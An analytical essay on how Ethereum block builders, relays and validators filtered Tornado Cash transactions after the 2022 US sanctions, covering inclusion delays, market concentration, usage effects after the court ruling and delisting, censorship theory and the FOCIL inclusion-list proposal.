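They report that sanctioned transactions carried more gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation, and suggest that users were paying extra to have them included in blocks. But average gas rose from about 45,000 in the five days before an address was sanctioned to about 440,000 in the five days after, and these figures look like amounts of computation, not prices. Mixer withdrawals require checking a zero-knowledge proof, which takes a lot of computation, so a larger share of withdrawals could produce the same rise even if nobody offered a bigger tip.

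### How long sanctioned transactions waited

Researchers measure delay by recording when a transaction first appears in the public pool and when it enters a block. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that the average wait for Tornado Cash transactions rose from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November, an increase of 85%.

Filtering probably caused some of this increase, but not necessarily all of it. The merge changed how Ethereum produces blocks between the two months, and ordinary transactions also took longer afterwards. August is also a poor baseline because the sanctions were in force for most of the month and Ethermine was already filtering, which would make the effect of filtering look too small. Waits varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 22 seconds in both months, so a few very slow transactions could change the average a lot.

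Comparing transactions within the same month avoids the first two problems. In November, ordinary transactions that paid similar fees and entered the same blocks waited 8.7 seconds on average, about 20 seconds less than Tornado Cash transactions. Yang and colleagues compared medians from the merge to the end of November and found a much smaller gap, with sanctioned transactions waiting 14.93 seconds and regular ones 8.87. Medians are less sensitive to a few very long waits, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

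*Estimating inclusion delays for censored transactions*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, found 133 transactions from sanctioned addresses among about a million on 1 February 2023. The choice of average matters, because their mean wait was 40.16 seconds but their median wait was only 23.02. The post also compared each sanctioned transaction with ordinary ones that were in the same block and had tips within 10% of its own. The median added delay was 11.43 seconds, or about one block. This is probably the best estimate of the added delay for a typical sanctioned transaction, although it covers only one day.

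Even the matched comparison leaves out transactions that users sent privately, because nobody sees when they were sent. In a later sample from February and March 2023, Wahrstätter and colleagues found that 16.8% of Tornado Cash transactions had skipped the public pool, against about 3.5% of all transactions. Some of those users may have avoided the delay by sending their transactions directly to a willing builder. The comparison also leaves out transactions that users gave up on before they got into a block, which would make the delays look shorter than they were.

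Still, the evidence strongly suggests that filtering delayed transactions rather than excluding them, as both Yang and colleagues and Boss and Bodó concluded. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, another forum post, describes how refused transactions got through. Small builders collected the Tornado Cash transactions that others had refused and put them into blocks in batches. The combined tips grew as more transactions waited, until a small builder could outbid a larger rival that filtered.

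### Why relays and builders show opposite trends

The best-known series comes from MEV Watch, a website that tracks the share of blocks delivered by filtering relays. That share was about 51% in October 2022. According to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*, it reached roughly 80% in November and had dropped to 27% at some point in 2023. Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend* reported the start of the decline, from a peak of 79% to roughly 70%.

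The rise from 51% to 80% probably reflects the spread of MEV-Boost rather than many relays suddenly starting to filter. Heimbach and colleagues found that filtering relays already delivered more than 80% of relayed blocks just after the merge, when few blocks went through relays. MEV-Boost's share of blocks grew from about 20% on the day of the merge to over 85% by 3 November, and the filtering relays' share of all blocks grew with it.

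The later fall was real and happened because validators moved to relays without filters, mainly Ultra Sound and Agnostic (the GnosisDAO relay in the table). Flashbots' relay delivered more than half of all blocks from November 2022 to January 2023, and 23% by the end of March.

The share of blocks made by builders that filtered rose from about 25% in November 2022 to 72% later, even though filtering appeared to decline when measured by relay.

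The two measures differ because builders and relays can have different policies. In late 2022, many builders that didn't filter every block sent blocks to Flashbots' relay because most proposers used it. Beaverbuild, for example, used Flashbots' relay and bloXroute's Regulated and Max Profit relays. It could send a block without sanctioned transactions to Flashbots and Regulated, and a block with them to Max Profit. The relay measure counts a beaverbuild block delivered by Flashbots as filtered, while the builder measure counts beaverbuild as a builder that includes sanctioned transactions.

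This gap was large for Flashbots. In Wahrstätter and colleagues' data, its builders made 22% of all blocks, close to the 25% in the builder series, but its relay delivered 46%, so more than half of the relay's blocks came from other builders.

Later, the relay measure understated filtering instead. Suppose a builder that filters makes 70 of every 100 blocks and sends them all through a relay that doesn't filter. The relay measure is then 0%, but a sanctioned transaction can't get into those 70 blocks, because the relay can't put back a transaction the builder left out. The builder measure is therefore usually more useful to someone trying to get a transaction into a block, unless the relays' filters are forcing builders to leave transactions out.

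Which firms filtered mattered more than how many did, because a few relays and builders handled most of the blocks. Only four of the eleven relays in Heimbach and colleagues' data advertised a filter, but they delivered about two thirds of relayed blocks. From November 2022, the top three of the 133 builders (Flashbots, builder0x69 and beaverbuild) together made more than half of all blocks.

Policies also changed. BloXroute's Max Profit relay delivered almost half of the relayed blocks with sanctioned transactions in the table, more than any other relay. According to Boss and Bodó, the company began filtering on that relay in December 2023.

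### The market in November 2026

Filtering relays now account for a much smaller share of deliveries. On 24 November 2026, MEV Watch attributed 16.4% of deliveries to them: 15.2% to bloXroute's Regulated relay and 1.2% to Flashbots. Tornado Cash came off the sanctions list in March 2025, so these relays now screen for other sanctioned addresses.

The 16.4% figure is uncertain because MEV Watch's total can change a lot with the day and with the label on a single relay. MEV Watch classifies relays by hand and doesn't check what is in their blocks. Another of its daily snapshots, with very similar builder shares, puts filtering relays at 38.7%. In that snapshot, the Regulated relay has 23.8% of deliveries and bloXroute's Max Profit relay adds 12.6%, whereas Max Profit adds nothing to the 16.4%.

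Counting deliveries can also misstate the share of blocks that filtering relays handled, because several relays can deliver the same block. The 38.7% snapshot has 15,287 deliveries for 6,485 blocks. MEV Watch argues that the double counting cancels out because it affects both parts of the ratio, but that is true only if blocks from filtering relays are duplicated as often as the rest. In this snapshot, the Regulated relay made 3,641 deliveries, or 23.8% of the total. If it delivered each block only once, it handled 56% of the blocks.

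The 56% delivery share is a poor estimate of how many blocks were filtered or how many are open to sanctioned transactions. Most blocks contain no sanctioned transaction, so a builder with no filter can send the same block to every relay, and the Regulated relay can accept it. A better estimate would need the builders' policies and the contents of their blocks.

Block building has become more concentrated. On 24 November, Titan built 53.3% of the blocks, followed by Quasar with 20.6%, BuilderNet with 10.7% and Eureka with 9.1%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. Heimbach and colleagues put this index at about 0.17 for builders from November 2022, equivalent to about six firms of equal size. The index is now about 0.35, equivalent to about three.

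*Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Sui, Öz and Thiery, 2025) reported that two builders were making 95% of MEV-Boost blocks. The top two now make about 74%, but Titan alone makes more than half. If Titan adopted a filter, it would immediately apply to most MEV-Boost blocks, even if no relay filtered.

### Titan's agreement with Phylax

In November 2026 Titan agreed with the security company Phylax to leave out transactions that break safety rules set for particular applications, though not to filter for sanctions. For example, a lending service might have a rule that no transaction may leave it owing more than it holds. Titan would then exclude any hack that broke this rule from its blocks.

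*Credible Blocks*, an earlier post on Flashbots' forum, describes the design behind this. Phylax calls the rules "assertions", and the builder acts as the "Assertion Enforcer", testing transactions against them as it builds a block. The post leaves to later work how secure hardware might let outsiders verify that the builder is running the checks honestly.

The agreement is controversial because it lets the builder that makes most of the blocks filter transactions. The case for it is fairly strong. Applications lose a lot of money to hacks, and a rule that protects one application's funds is much narrower than a ban on everyone who uses a mixer. If the application chooses the rule, users who dislike it can take their money elsewhere.

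The main worry is that once Titan has a working system for checking transactions against other people's rules, a government or a large customer could ask it to add more. A badly written rule could also block honest users, who might not know why their transactions were not getting through. Both problems could arise even if Titan acts in good faith.

It is also unclear how much protection Titan can provide alone. Other builders make nearly half of the blocks that proposers get from builders, and some proposers still build their own, so an attacker whose transaction Titan refuses may only have to wait for the next block. The delay could still help if the application shut down during those extra seconds, but reliably stopping hacks would require the other builders to enforce the same rules.

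## How behaviour changed after the sanctions, the court ruling and the delisting

Block records are good evidence of which firms filtered, but much weaker evidence of why people stopped using Tornado Cash or why some builders kept including its transactions after most had stopped. To find out why, researchers have compared behaviour before and after the sanctions of August 2022, the Treasury's court victory a year later, and the delisting of March 2025.

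Researchers would ideally compare mixers sanctioned at random with mixers left alone. A before-and-after study has only one group, so its estimate of an event's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Such a study is most convincing when the event was a surprise and its effects were quick. The sanctions meet both conditions well. The total value of TORN, the token whose holders vote on Tornado Cash's optional features, reached a local peak of about $40 million the day before the announcement and fell by about 60% over the next few days. If traders had expected the sanctions, they would have sold earlier.

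There was also no good comparison with a similar mixer that the sanctions didn't affect. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) followed a mixer on BNB Smart Chain that was similar to Tornado Cash. It had almost no deposits in July 2022 and slightly more after the sanctions. But that mixer was tiny, and some of its new users had probably come from Tornado Cash, so it can't show what would have happened without the sanctions.

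### The fall in use

Brownworth and colleagues made the most detailed study of the sanctions' effects, for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They collected data on deposits and withdrawals at Tornado Cash's ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and identified who built and proposed the blocks containing them. They could not see where anyone lived, so they could not tell who was breaking US law. They measured "cooperation" instead, which they defined as "behaving in a way that does not facilitate the processing of Tornado Cash transactions". A German who kept using the mixer therefore counted as not cooperating, despite probably breaking no US rule, and a builder that left out the German's deposit counted as cooperating whether or not the law required it to.

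Average weekly deposits and withdrawals fell by 72%, from about 2,280 to about 650. The number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three quarters, from 297 a week to 70.

These averages probably understate the initial drop, because the "before" period starts in January 2020, when Tornado Cash was new and had few users, and the "after" period runs to the end of 2023, when use had recovered a little. Wahrstätter and colleagues, who also counted the pools for other tokens, found that deposits and withdrawals fell 90% between July 2022, when there were 16,347, and October. CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Trading Volumes Nosedived 90% After U.S. Sanctions* (2023) reported that the analytics firm TRM Labs also found a 90% fall in volume. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reported a smaller fall of 68% from Chainalysis, another analytics firm,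 but that figure covers the money coming in over only the first 30 days.

Activity can rise in the first few days after sanctions, which could be mistaken for a lasting increase in use. On 8 August, 230 addresses withdrew a total of 48,900 ETH. Boss and Bodó found a similar pattern across sanctioned Ethereum addresses in general. The average number of transactions rose from about 12 in the five days before a listing to about 26 in the five days after it, but there was no clear difference between the 50 days before and the 50 days after.

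### Money returned to the pools

Far fewer people used the mixer, but the amount of money in it partly recovered, and a fuller pool hides each deposit better. Brownworth and colleagues found that three of the four ether pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, but the 100 ETH pool, which contains most of the money, held less.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. They tracked Tornado Cash on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until 19 June 2025, and reported that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ETH before the sanctions, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking.

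Their own totals don't fit this account very well. Each withdrawal takes out one deposit, so a pool's balance is its number of deposits minus its number of withdrawals, multiplied by the pool's fixed deposit amount. The last column of this table shows the balances calculated from their counts.

| Pool | Change in average balance after the sanctions (Brownworth and colleagues) | Balance on 19 June 2025 (from Cristodaro and colleagues' counts) |
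|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ETH | +154 ETH | 414 ETH |
| 1 ETH | +575 ETH | 2,944 ETH |
| 10 ETH | +1,627 ETH | 15,310 ETH |
| 100 ETH | −4,314 ETH | 129,400 ETH |
| All four | −1,958 ETH | 148,068 ETH |

The pools still held about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, less than just before the sanctions but far more than a third of 200,000. Either they never lost two thirds of their ETH, or they lost it and later regained it. Both possibilities are closer to the sharp drop and 2023 rebound that Brownworth and colleagues described than to a steady decline.

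Brownworth and colleagues' comparison overstates the recovery because its "before" average includes the early months, when the pools were nearly empty. A pool with a large balance can also offer less privacy than it appears to, because users have fewer people to hide among if a few people own most of the deposits or if many owners have abandoned theirs.

### Why people stopped

Filtering by block builders can't have caused much of the initial fall. Most of the fall came before the merge, when MEV-Boost was not yet running and Ethermine was the only large miner that was clearly filtering. Even after the merge, filtering typically delayed a transaction by about one block, or 12 seconds. Careful mixer users wait days between depositing and withdrawing, so this delay would matter little to them.

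Evidence from other blockchains supports the same conclusion. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use of Tornado Cash also collapsed on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, where Ethereum's builders and relays have no control. The eventual collapse is clear on both chains, but their account of its speed is inconsistent. They report a fall of more than 90% within a month on every chain, but also say that most of the BNB pools held up for several weeks.

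Other companies also made Tornado Cash much harder to use. Its main websites went down, and most people did not know how to reach the pools without them. The public copy of its code also went offline for a time, and Wahrstätter and colleagues point out that this kept others from setting up a replacement site. Fortune reported that Infura and Alchemy, which connect wallets to Ethereum, had blocked access to Tornado Cash, and that Uniswap, the largest decentralised exchange on Ethereum, had reportedly blocked addresses linked to it.

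Some centralised exchanges, where people swap crypto for ordinary money, began blocking transactions that involved the sanctioned addresses, which made mixed ether harder to convert into dollars. In the eight weeks after the sanctions, more than 85% of the ether withdrawn from the mixer passed through intermediary addresses before it reached an exchange or a trading application. Many users were probably trying to hide that it had come from the mixer.

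Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, went further and froze all the USDC in Tornado Cash's pools. It could do this because the USDC contract includes a list of blocked addresses, and a transfer from one of them fails even if a builder puts it in a block. Circle alone could therefore stop a withdrawal completely, while builders could only delay one. The freeze also trapped the money of any owner who had done nothing wrong. The contract for cbETH, a token that represents ether on deposit with validators, blocked Tornado Cash's addresses as well. But ether has no issuer with a blocklist, so nobody could freeze the ether pools, which most people used.

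Users lost the websites at almost the same time as they learnt that using the mixer might be illegal, so before-and-after data can't cleanly separate the two causes. The smallest pools recovered best, although losing the websites should have put off people with small sums the most, since they had the least reason to learn how to use the contracts directly. People with large sums had more to lose if an exchange rejected their money or a prosecutor investigated them. This suggests that legal risk did more lasting damage than the loss of the websites. The evidence is far from conclusive, since large depositors may have stayed away simply because the pools had too few deposits left to hide theirs.

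The effects of sanctions on other crypto services have also varied widely. Sanctions shut down the mixer Blender.io, but average monthly inflows to Garantex, a Russia-based exchange that OFAC listed in April 2022, more than doubled, according to Chainalysis figures. Both services had operators, so having someone in charge did not make a service easy to shut down. Garantex's operators were willing to keep running it, and its customers were evidently willing to keep using it.

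### Builders after the August 2023 ruling

On 17 August 2023 the district court in Texas upheld the sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues used the date to test whether builders respond when the law becomes clearer. For each of 65 weeks, starting around the merge, they measured the percentage of blocks that contained a Tornado Cash transaction. They allowed for a steady upward trend and estimated how far the percentage dropped after the ruling.

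Across all builders, it dropped by 0.18 percentage points, from about 1.4% on their trend line. The margin of error is wide enough that this could easily be chance. Among builders other than Titan and Faith, the two with the highest concentration of Tornado Cash transactions, it dropped by 0.79 points, from about 1.1%. That is a fall of roughly two thirds, and it is much less likely to be chance.

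Leaving out the builders that kept including these transactions exaggerates the fall, so the second figure doesn't measure the ruling's effect on Ethereum as a whole. It does show how abruptly the other builders changed. Towards the end of August, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Titan, which had built its first block only that February and had about a tenth of the market, included many of the transactions they left out. The number of blocks containing these transactions therefore fell only slightly.

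Without Titan, Tornado Cash users would have waited longer, but their transactions probably would still have been included. Among all builders, Titan and (for a short period) Faith accounted for over half of the blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, and smaller builders and proposers who built their own blocks presumably made most of the rest. Brownworth and colleagues call the situation precarious because nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the 12 builders in their study still included were in Titan's blocks, but that may overstate the dependence on Titan.

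The ruling may well have caused the change, but the indictment of two of Tornado Cash's founders, which prosecutors unsealed six days later, may also have caused it. Weekly data can't separate the effects of two events that close together, and a builder might find an indictment more alarming than a civil judgment.

Even if the ruling was responsible, it's not obvious that this was because it made the law clearer. It also made the law less favourable to builders, and an equally clear ruling in their favour would presumably have led them to filter less. A good test would be whether builders began including Tornado Cash transactions again after the Fifth Circuit's decision in November 2024, but Brownworth and colleagues' data end almost a year before the decision.

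They also looked at the whole network and saw no sign of censorship there, because the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose between September 2022 and December 2023. But that share depends on both how many of these transactions people send and how many builders accept them, so if use was recovering, it could have risen even while more builders were filtering.

### Cooperation further from the user

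Brownworth and colleagues concluded that cooperation weakened with distance from the user. Users reacted most strongly, followed by builders and then proposers, while ordinary nodes did not visibly react.

In Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), two of the researchers, Jon Durfee and Michael Lee, described the ten largest proposers in more detail. The number of Tornado Cash blocks per proposer ranged from zero to more than 700 in a month, but each proposer behaved much the same way throughout. The top two, which together proposed about 40% of all blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions before and after the ruling. From August 2023 nearly all of those blocks came from Titan.

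The ranking probably describes what happened, but distance from the user may not be the reason for it. Parties further from the user also learn less about each transaction before they have to act, and a proposer buying a block learns almost nothing. The measurements aren't quite comparable either, because a fall in the number of deposits is different from a firm adopting a filter. A foreigner who stopped using the mixer because its website was gone counts as cooperating, even if they didn't care about the sanctions. Some of the firmest refusals also came from companies outside this chain, such as Circle.

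### Did builders include these transactions on principle?

Brownworth and colleagues also compared priority fees in about 2.6 million blocks to test whether money could explain why some builders and proposers didn't cooperate with the sanctions. An ordinary block earned about 0.088 ETH in these fees, and a block with a Tornado Cash transaction earned 0.010 to 0.020 ETH less, depending on whether they adjusted for the builder and the month. They give the discount as 15% to 23%, although their estimates imply about 12% to 23%. Since non-cooperation didn't seem to pay, they concluded that its motives were philosophical. Durfee and Lee similarly credited large players who value censorship resistance for its own sake.

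This doesn't follow, because a builder decides whether to add a particular transaction to the block it is making, not whether to make an average block with a Tornado Cash transaction or an average block without one. Suppose a block would earn 0.050 ETH without a Tornado Cash withdrawal and 0.051 ETH with it. A builder that cares only about money and isn't worried about the law will include the withdrawal, and a proposer that cares only about money will take the higher bid. The block earns much less than the 0.088 ETH average, but both have made as much as they could.

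Including a Tornado Cash transaction in a full block could cost the builder money, because something else had to be left out, but too little to explain the 12% to 23% discount. In Boss and Bodó's data, the average sanctioned transaction in the days after a listing used roughly 440,000 units of gas, about 1.5% of the 30 million that a block could hold at the time. Even if it paid no tip and displaced transactions that paid average tips, the block would lose only about 1.5% of its fees. Most of the discount must therefore reflect differences between the blocks themselves.

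One likely difference is timing. Fees can jump from one block to the next when trading is busy, and adjusting for the month doesn't account for that. When ordinary transactions pay little, a few extra tips from Tornado Cash users are more likely to decide which builder wins the auction. In a busy slot, a large builder that filters can easily win without those tips. Sanctioned transactions would then tend to end up in low-fee blocks even if every builder and proposer were seeking profit.

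Boss and Bodó suggest that users of sanctioned addresses paid extra to get into blocks. This doesn't contradict the New York Fed's result, since a transaction can pay a high fee even if its block pays little overall, but their gas figures are weak evidence of such payments. Their finding that MEV poorly predicted which blocks contained sanctioned transactions is more relevant, because it suggests that firms followed general policies, though those policies could have come from principle, legal advice or habit.

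Builders outside the reach of US law had little reason to filter. Others may never have set up a filter, and a builder without one includes whatever pays. Titan was a new firm competing with established rivals and may have seen an advantage in taking transactions that they refused. The fee data can't show whether a builder had one of these motives or opposed filtering on principle.

The words and actions of a few individual validators are better evidence of conviction. The Defiant quoted two who refused to run MEV-Boost because of censorship, one of whom admitted that this was "less profitable" but said people needed to make a stand. They were giving up money for a principle, and the fee comparison doesn't show that Titan or the largest proposers did the same. But two people on social media are too few to show how common this was.

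Firms' principles did not reliably predict what they did, either. A month after the merge, while Flashbots' relay was refusing Tornado Cash transactions, its strategy lead, Hasu, publicly called the lack of a neutral relay a failure of the Ethereum ecosystem, according to The Block's *Flashbots' Hasu*. He apparently wanted other relays to carry the transactions his own company refused.

### After the delisting

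It is unclear how far use recovered after the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues say in their abstract that activity partially recovered, but in the body of the paper they find no rebound on any of the three blockchains. Their data cover only the first 13 weeks, when Roman Storm was still awaiting trial. The blockchain data company Bitquery examined every deposit and withdrawal at 19 Ethereum pools and found that lifting the sanctions affected activity as quickly as imposing them had.

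These accounts are hard to reconcile. Cristodaro and colleagues' reading seems to warrant some caution, because their description conflicts with their counts on more than the pool balances. They say that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. At that rate, the mixer would have reached the 201,751 deposits they recorded over its whole life in only about a year, so the weekly figure looks more like a peak than an average.

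Some of the recovery also came before the delisting. Wu and Bear, of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, counted about 16,000 transactions across all the mixers they studied in 2023, 21,000 in 2024 and 32,000 in 2025, as NewsBTC reported. They must have counted more narrowly than Brownworth and colleagues, whose weekly average implies over 30,000 a year for Tornado Cash alone, so only the trend is useful here, and it was already upward while the sanctions were in force. Some users may have returned because of the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which came four months before the delisting. Comparing only the months just before and after March 2025 would miss both effects.

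Counting only Tornado Cash also misses people who moved elsewhere. Wu and Bear found that nearly all mixing took place on Ethereum's main network before the sanctions, but that by 2025 almost half took place on cheaper networks connected to Ethereum, such as Arbitrum and Polygon. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see private transfers between blockchains or swaps made outside them, so they don't know how much of the lost activity moved elsewhere.

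Tornado Cash had about a quarter of the mixer market in 2025, while Railgun, a rival that checks deposits against lists of flagged addresses, had 71%. The NewsBTC article says the sanctions were better at driving away ordinary people who wanted privacy than at driving away criminals. TRM Labs found in 2023 that North Korean hackers had mostly moved from Tornado Cash to other mixers. Both findings could be right if the hackers switched services while many ordinary users gave up on mixing.

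## What partial filtering can achieve in theory, and a rule that would override it

Some builders and proposers kept including Tornado Cash transactions throughout the sanctions, and simple arithmetic shows why a few were enough to keep the mixer usable.

### How long a refused payment waits

Suppose firms that filter transactions build a share c of Ethereum's blocks, and each block has probability c of being theirs, regardless of who built the previous one. A sanctioned payment with a normal tip then gets into the next block with probability 1 − c. If it doesn't, it stays in the public pool and has the same chance 12 seconds later.

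The average wait in slots, W, satisfies W = 1 + cW, because the payment always uses one slot and has to start again with probability c. Solving this gives W = 1/(1 − c) slots, or 12/(1 − c) seconds.

| Share of blocks filtered | Average wait | Time for 95% of payments to get in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 slot (12 seconds) | 12 seconds |
| 50% | 2 slots (24 seconds) | 1 minute |
| 80% | 5 slots (1 minute) | 3 minutes |
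| 90% | 10 slots (2 minutes) | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 100 slots (20 minutes) | 1 hour |
| 100% | Never gets in | Never |

Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, used the 80% case on a developers' call ten days after the sanctions, according to Blockworks. He said the remaining transactions would still get into a block after about a minute on average.

Filtering half of all blocks delays a sanctioned payment by only 12 seconds on average, while going from 90% to 99% adds 18 minutes. The average wait doubles each time the share of unfiltered blocks halves. Filtering firms would have to build all but one in 7,200 blocks to delay the average sanctioned payment by a day. Ethereum has about a million validators, so around 140 of them could keep the average wait down to a day by building their own blocks without a filter.

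How much a delay matters depends on what the transaction is for. Wahrstätter and colleagues point out that Tornado Cash's contracts have no deadlines, so a late deposit works as well as a prompt one. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) gives examples of much more urgent transactions, such as a bid in an auction that is about to close and an order to sell an asset before its price falls further. If 80% of blocks are filtered and the auction closes in five blocks, or about a minute, a refused bid has a 33% chance (0.8 to the power of 5) of missing it, which is as bad for the bidder as exclusion.

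The formula also assumes that users must wait for a willing block maker to be chosen at random. But AI users could go straight to a supplier that does not filter.

### When filtered blocks come in runs

Ethereum picks each proposer at random, but the same few builders repeatedly win the block-building auctions. Spiesberger and Hartenstein cite evidence that two builders made more than 80% of blocks in 2024 and 2025.

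The formula still holds if a single filtering builder wins a random 80% of slots, and the average wait is still five slots. It fails if that builder's wins come in long runs, perhaps because the builder has an advantage whenever markets are busy. In an extreme case, 80 filtered blocks always come in a row, followed by 20 unfiltered ones. The filtered share is still 80%, but a payment sent at a random time waits about 33 slots on average, or nearly seven minutes.

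The share can also rise quickly if a large builder or a popular relay adopts a filter. Proposers can counter this with MEV-Boost's "min-bid" setting, which makes a proposer build its own block unless an outside builder offers more than a chosen amount. If enough proposers without filters used it, refused transactions would have a good chance of getting into a block during quiet periods, when bids are low.

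### From delay to exclusion

On the August 2022 call, Ansgar Dietrichs, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, argued that the network as a whole was not censoring as long as some proposers did not run filtering software. This is true only if the other validators accept those proposers' blocks.

The committee that votes on each block had about 30,000 members in 2025. If too few of them vote for a block, it drops out of the chain and the next proposer builds on the previous block. Besides leaving sanctioned transactions out of their own blocks, validators who wanted to enforce sanctions could therefore refuse to vote for, or build on, any block that contained one.

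A minority of validators that rejected other validators' blocks for including sanctioned payments would lose the votes and some of its rewards, but a majority would win the votes. Suppose 51% of validators filter. If they filter only their own blocks, a sanctioned payment waits about two slots on average. If they also reject other validators' blocks that include the payment, it never gets in. The remaining 49% would then have a strong reason to filter too, because they would lose any block that included the payment.

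Even a minority may be able to pressure others by threatening to discard their blocks. In a "feather fork", an attack that researchers first described for proof of work, miners with less than half of the computing power announce that they will try to discard any block containing a particular transaction. If another miner thinks the threat has a 2% chance of succeeding, including the transaction means accepting a 2% chance of losing the block's income in exchange for one tip, so many miners would leave it out.

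Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no proof-of-stake protocol can be censorship-resilient if more than half of its validators are censoring, even if every message arrives instantly. They call a protocol censorship-resilient if any transaction that an honest user sends to the honest validators enters the ledger within a set time, except with negligible probability.

The proof compares two hypothetical worlds, each with three groups of validators: P, Q and R. P and Q together make up more than half of the validators, and R follows the rules. In the first world, Q is filtering and P is attacking the network for some other reason. In the second, P and Q swap motives. In both worlds, P and Q stop communicating with R and produce a different ledger from R's. The messages look the same in both, so no protocol rule can be used to identify which group is filtering.

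The protocol therefore can't treat filtering by a majority differently from any other attack by a majority. Earlier research had already shown that no protocol can guarantee that honest users' transactions will keep being processed if attackers control more than half of the validators. Wahrstätter and colleagues' proof relies heavily on that result, because the two worlds show only that a protocol can't detect why a majority is misbehaving, and that limitation alone would not keep a payment out.

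Filtering relays delivered well over half of all blocks in late 2022 without excluding anyone, because validators still voted for everyone else's blocks. The 50% threshold therefore doesn't apply to that year's shares of filtered blocks. The theorem also covers only what a protocol's own rules can guarantee. If a majority did start excluding people, users could agree to abandon its version of the ledger, though this would be slow and disruptive.

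### Why validators did not refuse each other's blocks

There is no sign that a majority of validators ever tried this. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that use of Tornado Cash never fell to zero, which would have happened if a majority had rejected every block containing a deposit or withdrawal.

Seven holders of staked ether could form a majority, but only if Lido were one of them. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) lists the seven largest as Lido (22.3%), Binance (8.3%), ether.fi (5.2%), Coinbase (4.5%), Kraken (3.8%), Figment (3.7%) and Blockdaemon (2.7%), which together hold 50.5%. But Lido's validators were proposing blocks with Tornado Cash transactions in 2022. The other nine holders in the top ten have only 33%, so a majority without Lido would have needed many smaller validators.

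Validators had little legal reason to organise a joint rejection of other validators' blocks. It was doubtful whether they had to filter even their own, and the Treasury had not publicly asked them to reject anyone else's. A validator that acted early would also have lost part of its reward for voting against a block the majority accepted. Validators all own ether, too, which might well have lost value if a few companies had shown that they could shut people out of the network.

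Jiang and colleagues study how far this last worry would deter large validators. They analyse a scheme, proposed by Yeo and another co-author in 2025, that excludes validators rather than transactions. A coalition with at least half of the stake ignores everyone else's blocks and divides all the rewards among its members in proportion to their stakes. Validators sign up in random order. The coalition also needs a minimum number of members, because if it shuts out too many people, the public notices and the currency's price falls.

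Large validators, which Jiang and colleagues call whales, might seem certain to gain from this, but some of them could sign up too late and get nothing. Suppose that two whales have 25% of the stake each, thousands of small validators share the rest, and the coalition needs 80% of all participants. There are three possibilities:

- Both whales get in (a 64% chance). They have 50 of the coalition's 90 percentage points of stake, so they collect about 56% of the rewards.
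- Only one gets in (32%). It collects about 38%, and the other gets nothing.
- Neither gets in at first (4%). The coalition then has too little stake and has to keep recruiting, almost certainly until one of them joins.

On average, the two whales together collect about 49% of the rewards, slightly less than the 50% they would get without the scheme. A coalition that includes both is nearly the whole network, so it has little extra money to share, and a whale that is left out loses everything. Whales do better if the coalition can be small, because a small group can reach half of the stake only if it includes some of them.

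Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with Ethereum's actual stakes, grouped into 10,040 participants. The whales as a group began to lose once the coalition needed more than about 5,781 participants, or 58% of the total. Their theorem, which assumes that all whales are the same size, guarantees a loss only when the coalition needs at least 7,232. On Solana, another large blockchain, the simulated losses began at about 425 of 1,397 participants.

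This gives whales a reason to hope that nobody starts such a scheme, but much less reason to stay out of one that looks likely to succeed, since any whale left outside earns nothing. The assumption that members join in random order is also doubtful, because whales could organise the coalition themselves and join first, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work. A majority that rejected only the few blocks with sanctioned transactions would gain very little extra reward, so its members would probably care more about the law and the price of ether than about the rewards.

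### How FOCIL would force transactions in

Ethereum's researchers have designed a rule that would take most of the power to filter away from builders. It is called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or FOCIL. The "fork choice" is the method validators use to decide which version of the ledger to build on. Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, in *EIP-7805*, set out the proposal, which works as follows:

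1. In each slot, the network picks 16 validators at random to form a committee.
2. Each member looks at its own copy of the public pool, makes a list of pending transactions and broadcasts it.
3. The next proposer, or the builder it buys from, gathers the lists. The block has to contain every transaction that appears on any of them, provided that the transaction is valid and there is room.
4. The validators voting on the block have gathered the lists too, and they vote only for a block that satisfies them. A block that ignores the lists drops out of the chain, and its proposer loses the income from it.

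Builders could still add other transactions and choose the order, so they would keep most of their trading profits. But they could no longer leave out a listed transaction just because they objected to it. A builder could try to crowd it out by filling the block with its own transactions, but it would pay the base fee on all of them.

One committee member who does not filter is enough to get a transaction included. If 80% of validators filter, the chance that all 16 members do is 0.8^16, or about 3%, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one does not. The last column of this table assumes that builders include a sanctioned payment only when a list forces them to.

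| Share that filters | Average wait without FOCIL | Chance that at least one of 16 members does not filter | Average wait with FOCIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | 99.998% | 12 seconds |
| 80% | 1 minute | 97% | 12 seconds |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 81% | 15 seconds |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 15% | 81 seconds |

The comparison is probably unfair to FOCIL. Without FOCIL, a filter's effect depends on the share of blocks that are filtered, which a few builders can push very high. With it, the effect depends on the share of validators who would leave a transaction off their own lists, which is likely to be much smaller. Many validators in 2022 proposed filtered blocks only because they got them through Flashbots' relay. The assumption of independence is also much safer under FOCIL, because the network draws a new committee at random for every slot.
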